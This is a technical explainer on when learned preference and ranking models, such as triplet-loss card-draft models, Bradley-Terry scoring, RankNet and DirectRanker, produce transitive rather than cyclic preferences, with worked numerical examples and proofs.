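# Transitivity of learned preferences under a shared embedding model

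## Preferences, contexts and scores

A preference model predicts which of several options a person would choose. Engineers train such models on records of past choices and use them to order search results, recommend products and judge the answers of language models. In many of these uses, the value of an option depends on the circumstances of the choice. *Predicting Human Card Selection in Magic* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2021) studies a clear case of this in drafting, a format of the collectible card game *Magic: The Gathering* in which players assemble their decks one card at a time.

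In a draft, each of eight players opens a pack of 15 cards, keeps one and passes the rest to the next player, and this repeats until the packs are empty. After two more rounds with new packs, each player has 45 cards and uses about 23 of them in the final deck. Most cards have a colour and most decks use only two colours, so the cards a player already holds strongly affect which card is worth taking next. In records of 107,949 drafts from the simulator DraftSim, players took the two most popular cards 99.95% and 99.87% of the time on the first pick, when they held no cards. Over the whole draft, the two highest rates were 98%, for a colourless card that fits any deck, and 77%, for a white card. Bertram and colleagues attribute the refusals of the white card to players who were already collecting other colours.

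### Options, contexts and cycles

The cards in the pack are the *options*, the things a player chooses between. The cards already held are the *context*, which is whatever a preference is conditional on. These terms also apply to other problems. *A Comparison of Contextual and Non-Contextual Preference Ranking for Set Addition Problems*, a companion paper by Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2021), gives the example of a football team with excellent field players, for which a mediocre goalkeeper may be a better addition than the best striker. With a language model, the prompt is the context and the candidate answers are the options.

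A context-conditioned preference is a statement of the form "in context x, the player prefers A to B", written (A ≻ B | x). The preference is strict, so the player cannot also prefer B to A in the same context. Preferences in a context are *transitive* if, whenever the player prefers A to B and B to C, the player also prefers A to C. A *cycle* is a set of preferences that leads back to its starting point, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

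Preferences can form a cycle for ordinary reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) has an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 has a nicer green ball than box 3, and box 3 has a nicer blue ball than box 1. If a buyer sees no difference between the other balls in each comparison, a different color decides each one. The buyer then prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3 and box 3 to box 1, so no box is best.

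Transitivity as defined here constrains preferences only within a fixed context. A player holding white cards may prefer a white card A to a blue card B, while a player holding blue cards may prefer B to A, and neither violates transitivity. Even the three preferences A over B, B over C and C over A are compatible with transitivity if each belongs to a different context.

### Scores

A *score* is a number given to one option in one context, computed without looking at the other options. We write s(A | x) for the score of A in context x. Scores represent a player's preferences if the player prefers A to B in context x exactly when s(A | x) is greater than s(B | x).

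Scores can represent only some sets of preferences. If a player has a strict preference between every two options in a finite set, scores can represent those preferences exactly when they contain no cycle. A cycle rules out scores because, if the player preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, the score of A would have to be greater than itself.

For the other half, suppose there is no cycle. We start from any option, move to one the player prefers to it, and repeat. We can never return to an earlier option, because that would close a cycle. Since the set is finite, we must eventually reach an option to which the player prefers nothing. The player has a preference between every two options, so this option beats all the others. We give it the highest score, remove it and repeat the search among the rest. Each option then scores higher than everything removed after it, as the preferences require.

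If the player has a preference between every two options, those preferences are transitive exactly when they contain no cycle. If the player prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C, the player must prefer C to A, which creates a cycle. Conversely, if the preferences are transitive, any cycle can be shortened until two options are each preferred to the other, which is a contradiction. This proof requires a preference about every pair. If some are missing, scores may still agree with all the stated preferences, but they will also rank options between which the player has stated none. Course notes from Simon Fraser University allow for ties by using weak preferences ("at least as good as"), for which a score function exists exactly when the relation covers all pairs and is transitive.

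Having scores strongly restricts the possible patterns of preference. Three options form three pairs, and each pair can go either way, so there are eight possible patterns, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. A full pack of 15 cards has 105 pairs and therefore 2^105 patterns, about 4 × 10^31, of which only 15!, about 1.3 × 10^12, are rankings. The scores carry more detail than the ranking needs. Cheng (2026) points out in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the order unchanged.

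Bertram and colleagues compute their scores from distances. A neural network, a function with many numbers adjusted during training, turns each card into a list of numbers called its *embedding*, which can be read as the coordinates of a point in space. The same network turns the set of cards already held into another point, the *anchor*. A card's score is its distance from the anchor with the sign reversed, so the model rates nearer cards as better additions.

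### Preferences as probabilities

People's choices vary from one occasion to the next and from person to person, so describing them requires probabilities. Expert rankings for the first pick of a draft, for example, are rarely unanimous, even though players agree most on that pick. Let p(A, B | x) be the probability that a player in context x chooses A over B. A is at least as good as B for the player if this probability is at least one half, a convention that *CurmElo*, a paper on rankings from forced choices, credits to Block and Marschak.

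Transitivity comes in several strengths. *Weak stochastic transitivity*, the least demanding of the common ones, is ordinary transitivity applied to what people choose at least half the time. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, defines it as the condition that if A beats B and B beats C, each with probability at least 1/2, then A beats C with probability at least 1/2. Under the same two premises, *strong stochastic transitivity* requires A to beat C with a probability at least as large as the larger of the other two. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, lists a moderate form between them, which requires a probability at least as large as the smaller of the two.

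Suppose that, in some fixed context, players choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. All three figures are above 50%, so the majority preferences follow the order A, B, C and weak stochastic transitivity holds. The strong form fails because it requires players to choose A over C at least 90% of the time. The weak form would also fail only if players chose A over C less than 50% of the time, because the majority preferences would then form a cycle.

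*Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review by Rieskamp and colleagues that found much evidence that people violate the strong form of transitivity, but little that they violate the weak form.

The most common way to get from scores to probabilities is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

p(A, B | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A | x) − s(B | x))))

The probability of choosing A over B depends only on the *gap*, which is A's score minus B's. A gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B equals the gap. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so analysts often fix one option's score at zero and measure the others from there. The original model has no context, but here the scores depend on the context x, and the formula applies separately within each context.

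Any Bradley-Terry model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. A larger gap means a higher probability, so the probability of preferring A to C is at least as high as the other two probabilities. The model is stricter than this condition because adding gaps multiplies odds. In the example above, the odds are 9 to 1 for A over B and 4 to 1 for B over C, so the model must put the odds for A over C at 36 to 1, or about 97%. A figure of 95% would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but would not fit the model, and the actual figure of 60% is much too low.

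Cattelan fitted a Thurstone model to a survey of 303 students in Vienna, who compared six European universities in pairs as places for a semester abroad. The Thurstone model is a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model that uses the normal curve in place of the logistic one. With Stockholm fixed at zero, London scored 0.982 and Paris 0.561, so the model's probability of choosing London over Paris is 66%. Among students who stated a preference between the two, 67% had chosen London.

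Further down the list, Barcelona's fitted score (0.333) is just above St. Gallen's (0.325), although 144 students preferred St. Gallen and only 134 preferred Barcelona when the two were compared directly. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but they illustrate how a model with one score per option can contradict the majority on a particular pair. Each score pools an option's results against all its rivals, and Barcelona did better than St. Gallen against Milan and Stockholm.

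### The claim of 2021 and its ancestry

To choose from a pack, the model of Bertram and colleagues embeds the cards held, embeds each card on offer and takes the card nearest the anchor. It never compares two cards directly. Bertram and colleagues justify this by saying that the resulting preferences are "transitive w.r.t. the given anchor set". In their notation, where 𝒞 is the set of cards held:

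(c₁ ≻ c₂ | 𝒞) ∧ (c₂ ≻ c₃ | 𝒞) ⇒ (c₁ ≻ c₃ | 𝒞)

The stated reason is that one network embeds all the objects and always produces the same output for the same input, whatever an item's position in the comparison. The companion paper repeats the claim and the reason almost word for word, and adds that the principle also holds for preferences without a context.

Bertram and colleagues describe their method as an extension of Tesauro's work on backgammon in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1989). Tesauro wanted a network to learn from recorded expert moves. He argued that experts do not naturally think in scores, and that it is far easier to record which move an expert chose than to have the expert rate every legal one. So the network received two board positions at a time and was trained to match the expert's judgement of which was better.

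This raised the danger of a cycle, since a network that can only compare moves could rate a above b, b above c and c above a. Tesauro had proposed to find the best of n moves with only about n comparisons, by going through the list and keeping the best move so far. If there is a cycle, the move this method picks can depend on the order of the list. In the example, it picks c if the order is a, b, c and a if the order is b, c, a.

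Tesauro wanted the network's verdicts to have two properties. They should reverse exactly when the two positions swap places, and a symmetry between the weights (the adjustable numbers) in the two halves of the network ensures this. They should also be transitive, so Tesauro kept the halves separate. Each half receives only one position and reduces it to a single real number, and since real numbers have a consistent order, so do the positions. On the largest and hardest category of test positions, agreement with the expert's choice rose from 58% under the earlier method, which scored moves one by one, to 65%.

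*Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) applied a similar design, called RankNet, to web search. RankNet scores each item with a neural network and passes the difference between two scores through the logistic function, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. It can be applied to drafting by scoring the whole set of cards that would result from each choice. Bertram and colleagues instead give the network the held cards and the candidate card as separate inputs and compare their embeddings, with the held cards serving as the anchor.

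Tesauro attributes transitivity to reducing each alternative to one number, and says the symmetry between the weights only makes the verdict independent of the order of presentation. Bertram and colleagues attribute transitivity to using one network for everything. These differing explanations leave open what makes learned preferences transitive, and how useful that property is when the training data are human choices, which are noisy, cover only some of the pairs and may contain cycles that no set of scores can reproduce.

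## How recorded choices become a ranking

Bertram and colleagues call their method *contextual preference ranking*. It splits each recorded pick into small comparisons and trains a network to place each chosen card nearer to the player's deck than the cards the player passed on.

### From one pick to many comparisons

A draft log records the cards a player held, the cards in the pack and the card the player took. The method turns a pick from a pack of k cards into k − 1 training examples. Each example is a *triplet* of the cards held, the card picked and one of the rejected cards, and represents the preference (picked ≻ rejected | cards held). A first pick from 15 cards gives 14 triplets and the second pick gives 13. The last card in a pack gives none, because the player has no choice.

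The 14 triplets from a full pack leave 91 of its 105 pairs uncovered. In each of these pairs, the player rejected both cards, so the log does not show which of the two they preferred.

By the time a pack is empty, it has produced 14 + 13 + … + 1 = 105 triplets. A draft uses 24 packs, so it yields 2,520 triplets. Bertram and colleagues report 217,624,680 training examples, which is exactly what 86,359 drafts would yield. That many drafts is 80% of the DraftSim data, the share they used for training.

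### The network and the triplet loss

Decks and cards enter the network in the same format, a list of 265 numbers with one place for each card in the set. For a deck, each number is the count of copies held. For a single card, the list has a 1 in that card's place and zeros everywhere else. The network passes the list through several layers and returns an embedding of D numbers between −1 and 1. Bertram and colleagues tried values of D from 2 to 256. At the first pick the deck is empty and its list is all zeros, so the distance between a card's embedding and the empty deck's embedding can serve as a measure of the card's general strength.

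Engineers call this arrangement, in which one network processes several inputs separately and the outputs are then compared, a *Siamese network*. A more traditional design feeds both options into the network together and outputs which one is preferred. In their companion paper, Bertram and colleagues point out that this result may change when the two options swap places. Training on randomly ordered pairs reduces the problem but is not guaranteed to eliminate it. A Siamese network avoids it by processing each card separately.

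For each triplet the network runs three times, producing the anchor a (the embedded deck), the picked card's embedding p and the rejected card's embedding n. The *triplet loss* is the penalty that training tries to reduce:

L = max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m, 0)

Here d is the straight-line distance and m is a margin, which Bertram and colleagues set to 1. The loss is zero once the picked card is nearer to the anchor than the rejected card by at least m. Until then, training pulls the picked card and the anchor together and pushes the rejected card and the anchor apart. The force on the two cards stays constant until the loss reaches zero, when it disappears.

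Without a margin, the network could reach zero loss by giving every deck and card the same embedding. With m = 1, that solution has a loss of 1 on every triplet.

The network cannot always achieve the full margin. Each coordinate lies between −1 and 1, so no two points can be more than 2√D apart. With D = 2 that limit is 2.83, so at most three options can have distances to the anchor that all differ by at least the full margin. With D = 256 the limit is 32, and the maximum is 33 options. The network can still rank more options than this, because a ranking only requires the distances to differ.

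### An example in two dimensions

Suppose D = 2 and the network has placed a deck at (0, 0) and three cards at the positions below. The last column shows each card's distance from a second deck at (−0.6, 0.6).

| Card | Position | Distance from (0, 0) | Distance from (−0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| B | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| C | (0.96, −0.72) | 1.2 | 2.04 |

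For the first deck the ranking is A, B, C. If a player with this deck is recorded picking A over C, the loss is 0.5 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.3. The model ranks the two cards in the right order, but the gap of 0.7 is smaller than the margin of 1. If the player is recorded picking B over A, the loss is 1.0 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, because the model ranks them in the wrong order.

Training on the second example moves the points in the directions that reduce the loss fastest. If the points could move freely, a small step might take B inward to (−0.54, 0.72), A outward to (0.36, 0.48) and the anchor sideways to (−0.12, 0). B would then be 0.83 from the anchor and A would be 0.68 from it, and the loss would fall from 1.5 to 1.15. A would still rank first, so correcting the order would take more steps.

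In practice the points cannot move independently, because training changes the network's weights and every embedding depends on them. A step that brings B closer to this deck also shifts C, the other cards and all other decks, so the final positions are a compromise between millions of triplets.

The second deck shows how the context can change the order. The cards have not moved, but from (−0.6, 0.6) the nearest card is B, followed by A and then C. The points equally far from A and B form a straight line. A ranks above B for every deck on A's side of the line and below B for every deck on the other side. The two decks in the example lie on opposite sides.

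### Ranking a pack

Ranking a pack of 15 cards takes 16 passes through the network, one for the deck and one for each card. A pairwise model that compares every pair of cards needs 105 passes, or 210 if it tries each pair in both orders in case position affects the result. Tesauro's shortcut of keeping the best option so far would need only 14 comparisons, but it is unreliable if the results contain a cycle.

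Computation falls further because a card's embedding does not depend on the deck. A program can embed all 265 cards once, store the results and look them up during the draft. Each pick then requires one new pass, for the deck, and at most 15 distance calculations. A player makes 42 real choices in a draft, since the last card of each pack is forced, so the whole draft takes 42 passes. Comparing every pair at every pick would take 1,680 passes, even if each pair were run in only one order.

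Embedding the context separately also saves computation when the context is much larger than the options. *Neural Network-based Information Set Weighting for Playing Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2024) applies the method to a form of chess in which players see only small parts of the board. The context is everything a player has observed so far, and the options are the board positions consistent with those observations, about 1,100 on average. The network ranks these positions by how likely each is to be the real one.

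The observations fill 1,850 grids of 8 by 8 squares, while a board position fills 12. The Siamese network processes the observations once and compares the result with every position. Bertram and colleagues also trained a conventional network that takes the observations and one position together. It also gives each position a single number, but it has to process the 1,850 grids again for every position.

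### Distance as a measure of fit

Siamese networks are best known for judging similarity. In face recognition, for example, the anchor might be a photograph of a person, the positive example another photograph of the same person, and the negative example a photograph of someone else. Training brings photographs of the same person closer together, so a small distance means that two photographs are alike.

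Contextual preference ranking uses the same loss, but the examples come from players' choices. A small distance between a deck and a card therefore means that players with similar decks tended to take that card, which may be quite unlike the cards already in the deck. Bertram and colleagues note in their first paper that a drafter wants cards that complement the deck, which endlessly repeating the effects of earlier picks would not achieve. Similarity would make little sense as the criterion in the chess application, because a history of observations and a board position are different kinds of object.

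If two cards lie close together, their distances to any deck must be nearly equal, so the model rates them as about equally good additions to every deck. When Bertram and colleagues plotted the embeddings, cards of the same colour formed clusters, and many two-colour cards lay between the clusters of their colours, although the network had received no information about colour. Players mostly add cards in the colours they already hold, so cards of one colour tend to suit the same decks, which helps explain why they cluster.

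### The twin network

The companion paper compares this design with a *twin network*, which applies RankNet to whole decks. The twin network has no anchor and assigns a single number, u, to the deck that each choice would produce. To compare cards p and n for a deck 𝒞, it computes u(𝒞 ∪ {p}) and u(𝒞 ∪ {n}) and ranks the card with the higher value first.

For a pick of p over n, the loss depends on the gap g = u(𝒞 ∪ {p}) − u(𝒞 ∪ {n}):

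L = log(1 + exp(−g))

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the observed choice. It is 0.69 for a gap of 0, 0.31 for a gap of 1 and 1.31 for a gap of −1. Unlike the triplet loss, it never reaches zero, so every comparison continues to affect training. In the general version, Burges and colleagues also allow a target probability for each pair, such as 0.5 for a tie or the share of people who preferred one item. The triplet loss accepts only a winner and a loser.

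Bertram and colleagues kept the output of their twin network between −1 and 1, so the gap between two cards' scores can never exceed 2. The probability implied by that gap can never exceed 88%, however one-sided the players' choices are. This limit does not restrict the order in which the network can rank the cards.

Like the triplet network, RankNet learns from pairs but scores options one at a time. Burges and colleagues chose this because evaluating pairs at the time of use would be "prohibitively slow for many applications". Their data had up to 1,000 documents per search query, and 1,000 documents form 499,500 pairs. Microsoft's *RankNet*, a later retrospective by Burges, says that users had to see the top results within a few hundred milliseconds.

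During a draft, the twin network needs one pass for each card on offer, so a pack of 15 takes 15 passes, one fewer than the triplet network needs without stored embeddings. Storing results helps the twin network much less, because it scores the deck with each candidate card added, and every pick changes the deck. Over a whole draft, the twin network needs 357 passes, while a triplet network with stored card embeddings needs 42. The triplet network was also more accurate in the companion paper's comparison.

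### One comparison per pick

Splitting a pick into triplets skews the training data towards popular cards, because the picked card appears in up to 14 triplets and each rejected card in only one. Processing all the triplets is also slow, so engineers often use only one rejected card per pick. *Contrastive Learning of Preferences with a Contextual InfoNCE Loss* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2024) replaces the triplets with a single comparison between the picked card and all the other cards in the pack.

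Their loss uses the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, viewed as arrows from the origin. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a deck a, a picked card p and a pack P, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(τ cos(a, p)) / Σ exp(τ cos(a, c)) ]

where the sum runs over all cards c in P, including p, and τ is a positive number that the network learns. The fraction is the model's probability that the player takes p. If the pack has only two cards, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with τ cos(a, c) as the score of card c.

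The second deck in the example, at (−0.6, 0.6), has a cosine of 0.99 with B, 0.14 with A and −0.99 with C. With τ = 1, the model gives B a 64% chance, A 27% and C 9%. If the player picks B, training raises B's score and lowers the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so it pushes A's score down about three times as hard as C's. Raising τ to 5 would increase B's chance to 99% without changing the order.

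The model still picks the nearest card, because Bertram and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1. At that length, the squared distance between a and c is 2 − 2 cos(a, c), so the card with the largest cosine is also the nearest.

Bertram and colleagues adapt InfoNCE, a loss known from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. CLIP's training takes a batch of matching pairs and treats every other combination in the batch as a mismatch. In drafting, this would count a card as rejected even if it was never in the player's pack. They therefore build a table with one row per pick and one column per card in the set, and use a *mask* to record which cards were on offer. Only those cards are supposed to count towards the loss.

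The published pseudocode does not completely remove absent cards, because it multiplies the table by the mask. Even if the mask were 0 for absent cards, each would still add exp(0) = 1 to the sum. A program has to set a card's score to minus infinity to make its probability exactly zero.

The new loss made it practical to use every rejected card. One pass through the training data took 53 minutes, compared with 48 minutes for triplets with one random rejected card per pick. Using all the triplets took almost 12 hours, partly because the batches had to be ten times smaller to fit in memory.

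### Separate encoders for decks and cards

The 2024 model also abandons the single network for decks and cards, because it describes cards differently. The original list of 265 places has no room for the new cards that the game's publisher releases several times a year. *Learning With Generalised Card Representations for "Magic: The Gathering"* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2024) instead describes cards by their features, rules text and pictures, so that a network can also process cards absent from its training data.

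This made decks harder to represent. With the original lists, adding up the cards in a deck loses nothing, because each place counts the copies of one card. But two cards that cost 2 and 4 have the same total cost as two cards that cost 3 each, so adding up features loses information. Bertram and colleagues therefore entered a deck as a table with 45 rows, one for each card a player can hold, and filled the unused rows with zeros.

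A table and a single card no longer have the same format, so each needs its own *encoder*, a network that converts it to a common format. In this paper, both encoders feed into a shared Siamese network, which produces the final embeddings, and training still uses the triplet loss. The InfoNCE model removes the shared final network. Its deck encoder reuses the card encoder to process each held card, but decks and cards then go through different layers to reach the common space. All the cards on offer still go through the same card encoder.

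### Scoring without distances

*DraftFM* (Ward, 2026) also does not use distance. One encoder processes every card, and another part of the network summarises the deck. A scorer network then takes the card's embedding, the deck summary, the two multiplied number by number, and details such as the stage of the draft and the player's record, and returns one score for the card. The same scorer handles each card in the pack separately, and the other cards matter only when the model converts the scores into probabilities. Ward trained the model on 149 million picks from 29 card sets, with a loss that, like masked InfoNCE, compares the picked card with the rest of the pack.

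A language model can draft without scoring cards one at a time. In *UrzaGPT*, Bertram (2025) gave language models a prompt listing the deck and the entire pack and asked them to name one card. A model's answer can then depend on which other cards the prompt lists and in what order. Before further training on draft data, the smaller models often gave unclear answers or named cards that were not in the pack. A method that sorts the cards on offer cannot make the second error.

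## Why rankings within one context cannot contain a cycle

The proof that a model of this kind has transitive preferences within a context takes only a few lines. Take one context and one network whose weights no longer change. The network turns the context into an anchor a and each option A into a point e(A). The distance between them, d(a, e(A)), is a single real number, and the model prefers the option with the smaller number. If it prefers A to B and B to C, then

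d(a, e(A)) < d(a, e(B)) < d(a, e(C))

so A is nearer to the anchor than C, and the model prefers A to C. Longer cycles are impossible for the same reason, because some option would have to be nearer to the anchor than itself.

The proof relies only on distance being a number. It also holds for any other function that takes the context and one option and returns a number, including the cosine in the 2024 model and the scorer network in DraftFM.

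The proof doesn't depend on training either. A network with random weights has transitive preferences, and so does one trained on picks decided by coin toss. Transitivity comes from the form of the model, so it is not evidence that players' preferences are transitive or that the model predicts them well. If players' choices formed a cycle, the model would still produce a ranking, which would contradict at least one of those choices.

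### Sharing between decks and cards

The reason Bertram and colleagues gave in 2021 is that one network embeds everything and always gives the same output for the same input. This reason combines several properties, and the proof does not need the deck and the cards to go through the same network. If we replaced the anchor with the output of a second network, or with a random point, each card would still have one distance from it.

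The 2024 model with the InfoNCE loss is an example, since decks and cards go through different final layers. Bertram and colleagues say that reusing the card encoder for held cards helps training but is not strictly necessary. In the same paper, they give a different reason for transitivity, one closer to the proof above. They attribute it to distances in the embedding space and do not mention a shared network.

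Preferences can be transitive even if the cards do not share an embedding network. In their first paper, Bertram and colleagues describe an earlier network for the DraftSim data that takes the deck as input and returns a score for each card in the set. A program then picks the card in the pack with the highest score. This network never embeds the cards on offer, but its preferences for a given deck are still transitive because each card has one score.

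### The same number in both positions

The argument against cycles assumes that each option has the same score whether it is listed first or second. Suppose a model computes a score u for the option listed first and v for the option listed second, and prefers the first option if u is greater than v. Let u(A) = 0.6, u(B) = 0.5, v(A) = 0.4 and v(B) = 0.3. With A listed first, A wins by 0.6 to 0.3. With B listed first, B wins by 0.5 to 0.4. Each option beats the other when listed first, even though the model reduces every option to a real number before comparing.

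Transitivity in Tesauro's backgammon network requires symmetry between the weights of its two halves as well as their separation, though Tesauro credits only the separation. Separate halves with different weights would compute different functions, u and v, so separation alone does not guarantee transitivity. In Tesauro's design, the two halves have identical weights up to the last step, where the weights are equal and opposite. The output therefore depends on u(A) − u(B), with the same function u on both sides.

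There is an exception. If u(A) is never greater than v(A) for any option, then A beating B and B beating C implies

u(A) > v(B) ≥ u(B) > v(C)

so A beats C. A model of this kind might require the first option to lead by at least 0.2 before declaring it the winner. Its wins are transitive, but it gives no winner for pairs that are closer than that. Using the same function in both positions avoids this restriction, and leaves a pair undecided only if the two numbers are equal.

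### A shared embedding that produces a cycle

Sending every option through one network is not enough to prevent cycles. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) modeled preferences between answers from a language model. One network embeds each answer together with the prompt, regardless of the other answer or which comes first. For the options, the design therefore has the property that Bertram and colleagues cited in 2021. It can still represent cycles because it does not compare the answers by their distance to an anchor.

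In the simplest version, each embedding v has two coordinates and the model compares answers A and B with the formula

s(A ≻ B | x) = ⟨R v_A, v_B⟩

Here R is a matrix that turns a vector anticlockwise by 90 degrees, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. Zhang and colleagues call R a *skew-symmetric operator*, because swapping the answers reverses the sign of the result. They scale the embeddings to length 1, so the formula gives the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. The logistic function then turns the result into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

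Now place three answers on a circle, 120 degrees apart:

| Answer | Angle | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) |

Turning A by 90 degrees gives (0, 1), and its inner product with B is 0.87. The angles from B to C and from C to A are also 120 degrees, so each answer beats the next by 0.87, a probability of 70%. The full model also multiplies the result by a factor that depends on the prompt. A factor of 5 would raise all three probabilities to 99%. Either way the results form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them.

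If we compare the same three points by their distance from an anchor, the cycle disappears. From an anchor at (0.5, 0.2), the distances are 0.54 for A, 1.20 for B and 1.46 for C, so the ranking is A, B, C. Other anchors give other rankings, and an anchor at the centre of the circle makes all three tie, but no anchor produces a cycle.

The sine rule also produces a ranking if all the embeddings lie on one side of a line through the origin. Their angles then fall within a half-turn, so the answer further clockwise always wins. Zhang and colleagues obtain the Bradley-Terry model this way, by giving each answer the embedding (r, c), where r is its score and c is the same constant for every answer. The formula then reduces to c(r_A − r_B). If c is positive, all the points lie on a horizontal line above the origin.

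Preferences can still violate the stricter forms of transitivity when all the embeddings lie on one side of a line. If answers A, B and C are at 0, 80 and 160 degrees, the model gives A a 73% chance of beating B and B a 73% chance of beating C, but A only a 58% chance of beating C. These probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but not the strong form.

With more coordinates, the model adds up several such sine terms. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k coordinates are enough to reproduce any pattern of results between k answers, as long as swapping two answers reverses the sign of their result. The model still needs only one pass through the network per answer, followed by a small calculation for each pair of embeddings. Embedding each answer separately therefore reduces the number of passes whether or not the preferences are transitive, but if they are not, there may be no best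 answer.

### DirectRanker and the single output neuron

Most networks compare options by calculating with embeddings, so it is useful to know which calculations are safe. Köppel, Segner and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited*, proved a theorem about this for DirectRanker, a network that ranks documents for a search query. DirectRanker sends both documents through the same network f, subtracts one embedding from the other and passes the difference to a single output neuron. The neuron multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and applies an activation function τ:

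r(A, B) = τ(w · (f(A) − f(B)))

A positive output means A ranks above B. The theorem requires τ to keep the sign of its input and to give opposite outputs for opposite inputs, as the hyperbolic tangent does. The neuron must also have no *bias*, a constant that neurons usually add to the sum. Under these conditions, for any network f, the overall network's preferences are transitive and reverse when the documents swap places.

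The proof works by multiplying out the bracket. Writing g(A) for w · f(A) gives

r(A, B) = τ(g(A) − g(B))

so the network compares two scores, even though its designers never asked for any. For example, let f(A) = (2, 1), f(B) = (0, 3) and w = (1, 0.5). The difference between the embeddings is (2, −2), and the neuron's sum is 2 − 1 = 1. Scoring the documents separately gives g(A) = 2.5 and g(B) = 1.5, which also differ by 1. If g(A) is at least g(B), and g(B) is at least g(C), then g(A) is at least g(C), and transitivity follows.

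A bias would favor the document listed first. If g(A) exceeds g(B) by 0.3 and the bias is 0.5, the neuron's sum is 0.8 with A first and 0.2 with B first. Both sums are positive, so each document beats the other when it is listed first. This is the same problem that arose with u and v, where u = g + 0.5 and v = g.

A bias does no harm if the network adds it to both scores before the subtraction, because it then cancels out. In *Pair2Score*, Hallaç and Oğul (2026) compare two essays by embedding each with a language model of about a billion parameters, turning each embedding into a score with a linear layer that has no bias, and subtracting one score from the other. They point out that reversing the order of the essays reverses the preference and leaves its margin unchanged. The preferences are also transitive because the output is a difference between two scores, and they would remain so with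 a bias in the linear layer.

Köppel and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had rigorously proved these properties for a ranking model before, although Tesauro had sketched the essential argument three decades earlier. RankNet is a special case of DirectRanker in which τ(z) = tanh(z/2), which is the Bradley-Terry probability rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

They also proved that any transitive ranking of a finite set of documents, with or without ties, has a score function that a large enough DirectRanker can approximate, provided that no two documents have the same features but different ranks. The proof assigns scores one document at a time, giving the first document 0. A document that ranks above all the earlier ones gets the highest score so far plus 1, and one that ranks below them all gets the lowest score minus 1. A document that falls between two others gets the midpoint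 of their scores, and a tied document gets the same score as its equal. For a finite set of distinguishable options, the design therefore excludes cycles without excluding any transitive ranking. The result concerns what the network can represent, and training may still fail to find the right weights.

Transitivity also simplifies training. If documents come in five grades of relevance, there are ten pairs of different grades. Köppel and colleagues argue that comparing only the four pairs of neighbouring grades is enough, since the order of the other six follows from these.

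### Deeper comparisons

The theorem allows only one neuron after the subtraction. If we replace that neuron with a network with hidden layers, the preferences can still reverse correctly when the options swap places, but they may no longer be transitive.

PrefNet is a design that allows such layers. Valentini-Botinhao, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting pairwise preferences between TTS audio stimuli using parallel ratings data*, built it to predict which of two recordings of computer-generated speech listeners would prefer. One encoder processes both recordings, and a further step computes a difference d between them. A network f then processes the difference twice, once with its sign reversed, and the prediction depends on

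f(d) − f(−d)

Swapping the recordings turns d into −d, which reverses the sign of this expression for any f. If f is linear, any bias cancels and the expression equals 2w · d, so the theorem applies.

A small example shows what can happen if f has a hidden layer. Suppose the encoder gives each option a single number, with A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, and let

f(d) = max(d, 0) − 3 max(d − 1, 0)

A network with two hidden units can compute this function exactly. For A against B, d is 1 and the output is f(1) − f(−1) = 1 − 0 = 1. B against C gives the same result. For C against A, d is −2 and the output is f(−2) − f(2) = 0 − (−1) = 1. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, which is a cycle. The option with the larger number wins when the numbers differ by 1 but loses when they differ by 2. Giving each option a single number therefore guarantees transitivity only if the model always prefers the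 larger number, or always the smaller one. DirectRanker meets this condition because its activation function keeps the sign of its input.

In the PrefNet experiments, f had only one layer. If that layer is linear, the versions of PrefNet that encode each recording separately are transitive. Another version first aligns the recordings with an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to moments in one recording that match moments in the other. A recording's contribution to the result then depends on which recording it is compared with, so this version can produce cycles even with a linear f. Valentini-Botinhao and colleagues were concerned only with consistency under swapping, which they expected to make learning more efficient. In one comparison, adding this consistency raised accuracy on held-out listening tests from 68.8% to 71.0%.

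*Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* (2023) uses an even more flexible form, f(A, B) − f(B, A), where f takes both options as input. This form can represent every comparison that reverses sign when the options are swapped, including every cyclic one. The model outperformed RankNet on synthetic preferences with a component that no difference of scores can represent, and its advantage shrank as that component became weaker.

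### Learning transitivity from data

A model can also learn transitive preferences from its training data, even if its design doesn't guarantee them. *SortNet* (Rigutini, Papini and colleagues, 2023; first presented at a workshop in 2008) takes this approach. Its network receives the features of two objects together and has two outputs, one in favour of each object. Every hidden unit has a partner with the same weights, except that those for the first and second objects are swapped, so swapping the objects swaps the two outputs exactly. A standard sorting algorithm then uses the network to decide which of two objects should come first.

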